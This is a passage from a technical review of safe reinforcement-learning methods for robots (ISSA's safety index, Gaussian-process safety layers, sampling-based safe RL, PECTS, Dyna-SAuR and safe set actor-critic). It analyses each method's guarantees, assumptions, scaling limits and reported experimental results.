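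The strict inequality also closes a gap in ISSA's search proof, which requires the safe actions to fill a small cube. Because U varies continuously with the action, if one action satisfies the inequality, all sufficiently close actions do too.

Collecting the records takes nearly as much access as a simulator provides. The designer has to put the robot into every grid state, at the right speed, and may have to try several actions in each one. On a physical robot, a crash will already be unavoidable in some of these states.

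### How to read the guarantee

Zhao and colleagues prove that if φ is zero or less, it is also zero or less at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. In their main example, δ is 1 percent. The error bound in that example holds for all states and actions at once with 99 percent probability, so the 1 percent risk applies to the whole run. If each step instead carried an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps would be 0.004 percent.

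The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, noise-free measurements, a bounded range of states and known limits on how fast the dynamics can vary. It also assumes that in every state, some action raises ḋ. A wheeled robot barely meets this last condition. If the example robot stands still and faces sideways to the obstacle, it can drive forward while turning away at 3 radians per second, but in 0.02 seconds this raises ḋ by only about 0.006 metres per second, compared with 0.1 for full braking in a head-on approach. The largest permitted grid spacing τ is proportional to the square of the smallest achievable increase, so covering the sideways case would require a spacing nearly 300 times smaller than the head-on case would.

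With σ = 0, the index has no margin at the edge of the forbidden zone. A robot exactly on the boundary has φ = 0 and counts as safe, so any error in the measured distance can put it inside the zone.

### The robot arm and Safety Gym

In the first experiment, which followed the theory, a simulated arm with two joints and 1-metre links moved at random near a wall 1 metre from its base. The state consisted of the two joint angles and the two joint speeds, which were limited to 0.1 radians per second. Zhao and colleagues started with τ = 0.5 and reduced it by 1 percent at a time until it satisfied the formula. This took about 105 rounds and ended at τ = 0.174, with 2,516 records. With η = 0.05, the rule gave k = 2.54.

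To check that safe actions exist, they sampled 100 combinations of joint speeds at each position of the arm. Many of the resulting states had no safe action with k = 0.1, but all of them had one with k = 2.54. U stayed above the true φ throughout two runs of 2,000 steps. In further runs with different grids, the gap between U and φ narrowed as the grid became finer.

At the stated control period of 1 millisecond, the runs of 2,000 steps last only two seconds, and a joint can turn by at most 11 degrees in that time. The settings are also hard to reconcile. For φ to fall by 0.05 in a millisecond with k = 2.54, ḋ must rise by about 0.02 metres per second, which takes an acceleration of about 20 metres per second squared. In the one record the paper prints, both joints accelerate at less than 1 radian per second squared. A replication would need the acceleration limits, which the paper does not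 give.

For Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues used a deep Gaussian process, a neural-network approximation that can handle far more data. They note that the error bound, and with it the guarantee, no longer holds for this model. They report in the preprint that, instead of a grid, they used the first million steps of an ordinary PPO agent's training as the records, which took about 2.5 hours to run. They then calculated k from those steps alone, which cover a small part of the state space.

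Over all of training, the new layer's cost rate was 1.0 percent of plain PPO's in one of the Goal settings and 0.06 percent in one of the Push settings. Agents with the layer earned 94 and 88 percent of PPO's return, respectively. PPO-SL, whose learned model has no error bound, had slightly higher cost rates than plain PPO in both settings.

These figures leave out the data collection. The PPO agent that supplied the million steps had no safety layer, so it could drive into hazards. This is harmless in simulation, but on a physical robot it would be the most dangerous part of the procedure. Zhao and colleagues say the near-zero violations align with their probabilistic guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover these runs, so the results are separate evidence that a learned model can work.

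### Why the grid does not scale

Zhao and colleagues list the amount of data and computation the grid requires as a limitation. Halving the spacing in the arm's four-dimensional state space multiplies the number of records by 16, to about 40,000. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process exactly is proportional to the cube of the number of records, so fitting would take about 4,000 times as long. In Safety Gym, the model predicts 12 sensor readings of the robot's own motion, so a grid with only ten values for each would have a trillion states.

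The formula for checking τ is also flawed, because its bound on the model's uncertainty grows as the grid becomes finer. Zhao and colleagues state that this bound goes to zero, but it contains the number of records multiplied by τ, and in four dimensions halving τ makes that product eight times as large. A designer whose first grid fails the check may therefore find that each finer grid fails by more, even though the true uncertainty shrinks. The preprint also contains a better bound, which depends on τ but not on the number of records and does go to zero as τ does. Zhao and colleagues used it for Safety Gym because the deep model does not supply the quantities that the first bound requires.

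### Safety on every plausible model

Three methods from 2026 also test candidate actions or policies on learned models, and none of them needs a grid. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a set of complete models from a Gaussian process, each a different guess at the robot's dynamics. Before each run, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the expected total cost below a limit on every model. The policy must also visit states where the dynamics are uncertain enough to be worth learning about. After the run, the algorithm uses the new data to restrict each model to dynamics that are still plausible. Learning stops when no safe policy can reach such uncertain states.

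The proof relies on the set of models being large enough that at least one is close to the real robot, so a policy that is safe on all of them is safe in reality. The algorithm lowers the cost limit slightly to allow for the remaining gap between that model and the robot. Vignola and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy the robot runs stays within the original limit, and that learning ends after a finite number of runs with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the robot can reach through safe changes.

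The proof requires a prior model with a known bound B on how far the real dynamics depart from it, and at least one policy that is safe on every model the prior allows. For four state variables and 99 percent confidence, it also requires at least 32 models if B is 1 and at least 300 million if B is 3. These are minimums because the formula for the number of models adds another term for how close the best model must be. With noise of 0.01 per step, a maximum cost of 1 per step and runs of 100 steps, lowering the limit by no more than 1 requires a model within 0.0000005 of the real dynamics. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

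Their guarantee is also weaker than ISSA's, because it limits only the expected total cost of a run. The limit cannot be zero, because costs are never negative and the initial policy's expected total cost must be strictly below the limit. They list enforcing constraints at every step as future work.

In simulated pendulum and cartpole tasks with five random seeds, the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout learning, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. The researchers also tested the approach on a physical remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres while choosing actions 60 times a second. Here they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, to which the proof does not apply, and started from recorded drives of the real car. They measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions.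 Over three seeds, the car improved on its initial policy and remained safe, whereas a version that used only the ensemble's average lost more energy in collisions.

All the checking happens during policy training, so the car does not have to wait for a search before each action. But nothing corrects an individual action that turns out to be dangerous.

### Planning ahead, with a fallback

ISSA has no instructions for a state without safe actions. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply some. Their method, PECTS, plans 25 or 40 actions ahead with an ensemble of neural networks that predict both the next state and its spread. It also learns a barrier function h, which is positive where the robot is safe and so has the opposite sign to φ. A planned action passes if

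h(predicted next state) − L·(predicted spread) ≥ 0.95·h(current state)

where L limits how steeply h can change. At each control step, PECTS samples a batch of action sequences and simulates each one several times. If a sequence fails the test at some step, PECTS replaces its actions up to that point with those of a randomly chosen safe sequence, then continues the simulation. If every sequence fails, it starts again with a new batch. After five failed attempts it switches to recovery, in which it ignores the reward and looks for the sequence with the best safety margins, giving the most weight to the earliest steps.

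Kaypak and colleagues also derive the margin needed to cover model errors. An action must pass by at least L times the sum of the errors in the predicted mean and spread. The calculation is the same as for φ, with L replacing the index's sensitivity to distance and speed. Training encourages such a margin, but the planner accepts actions without one, so the guarantee holds only if the margin happens to be large enough.

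When it is, and the learned safe region lies inside the real one, their theorems give an upper bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe region within a given number of steps. In a test drive with a simulated car, the bound from earlier work was close to 1 throughout and therefore useless. Their bound, calculated from the true noise distribution, was close to zero over a horizon of 25 steps (half a second). Over horizons of 40 and 50 steps, it rose whenever the car came near a wall.

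The measured results are much better than the bounds. The researchers trained five policies for each of six simulated tasks and ran each policy 200 times. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation. The second method plans with a similar ensemble but uses a learned classifier of safe states instead of a barrier.

| Robot and task | PECTS | Planner with classifier | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
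|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 94.7 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100 | 100 | 94.5 | 99.7 |
| Car, circle | 100 | 89.5 | 94 | 100 |
| Car, goal | 100 | 100 | 84.8 | 99.5 |
| Point mass, circle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Point mass, goal | 100 | 100 | 86.4 | 98.4 |

PECTS also reached the goal in at least 98 percent of runs. On the circle tasks it earned 4 to 7 percent less reward than the planner with the classifier, which was just as safe on two of the three. All these figures describe trained policies. Early in training, PECTS often found no safe sequence and had to use recovery, and Kaypak and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred then. PECTS needs a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, but it needs no description of the obstacles in advance. For the point mass, which cannot stop instantly, the sensor had to treat obstacles as larger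 the faster the robot approached them, which serves much the same purpose as the ḋ term in φ.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains a second agent to act as the safety layer and uses neither a designed index nor a barrier function. In each state this agent chooses a flat boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and the layer moves the nominal action to the nearest permitted one.

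The second agent trains only inside a learned model, an ensemble of neural networks. It earns a reward for every step on which the simulated robot stays safe and the networks' predictions agree. If the robot fails or the predictions differ too much, the simulation ends with a large penalty. An extra term discourages boundaries that forbid more than necessary. The method needs no explicit error margin because the layer learns to keep the robot where the model is reliable. As the robot collects data, the reliable region grows, and the layer is retrained from scratch and permits more.

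The designer has to supply a definition of failure and some initial data. The flat boundary brings back the assumption that ISSA was designed to avoid. On the wet floor from the earlier example, only braking commands between −3 and −2 are safe. The boundary "−2 or lower" would change a proposal of +3 to −2, but it would let through −4.5, which would lock the wheels. Eisele and colleagues leave systems in which the action does not enter linearly for future work. They offer no proof that the trained layer is safe, and say that safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate in the region classed as reliable.

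Dyna-SAuR was tested with ten random seeds on a cartpole that had to reach a goal near its limits, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six controls. It had at most one failure per seed on the cartpole. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods: PPO-Lagrangian, a similar method that learns its boundaries by interacting with a simulator, and a model-based method without safety measures. These counts exclude any failures in the initial data. Among the three safe methods, Dyna-SAuR had the highest return on the cartpole. On Walker, its return equaled PPO-Lagrangian's, but it stopped improving early because the reliable region grew too slowly.

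Once trained, the layer evaluates one network and solves a small quadratic program, with no search. The result on Walker is also encouraging because ISSA's index worked worst on legged robots in Sun and colleagues' tests, although the tasks differ too much to compare the numbers.

### Learning the safety test without queries

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced safe set actor-critic, an earlier method that keeps the safety index but uses no model. The algorithm trains a neural network on the robot's past transitions, rather than querying a simulator, to estimate how an action will change φ, much as other algorithms learn to estimate future reward. The policy then learns to earn reward under the constraint that φ meets its limit at the next step, and a Lagrangian method balances the two. S-3PO also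 trains a policy on changes in φ, but it takes them from ISSA's queries.

The designer needs no simulator or error margin, but must provide a safety index φ for which safe actions exist, and the robot must be able to measure φ. Ma and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, training converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The trained policies had no violations in their simulations. They also ran a policy on a real vehicle controller connected to a simulated vehicle.

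None of this protects the robot while it learns, because the network has to be trained on examples of dangerous actions before it can identify them. Collecting these examples is less dangerous with the index than with a penalty for crashing. In the example with k = 0.5, a robot that speeds up towards an obstacle from 0.68 metres away produces a transition in which φ rises above zero while it still has more than half a metre in which to stop.
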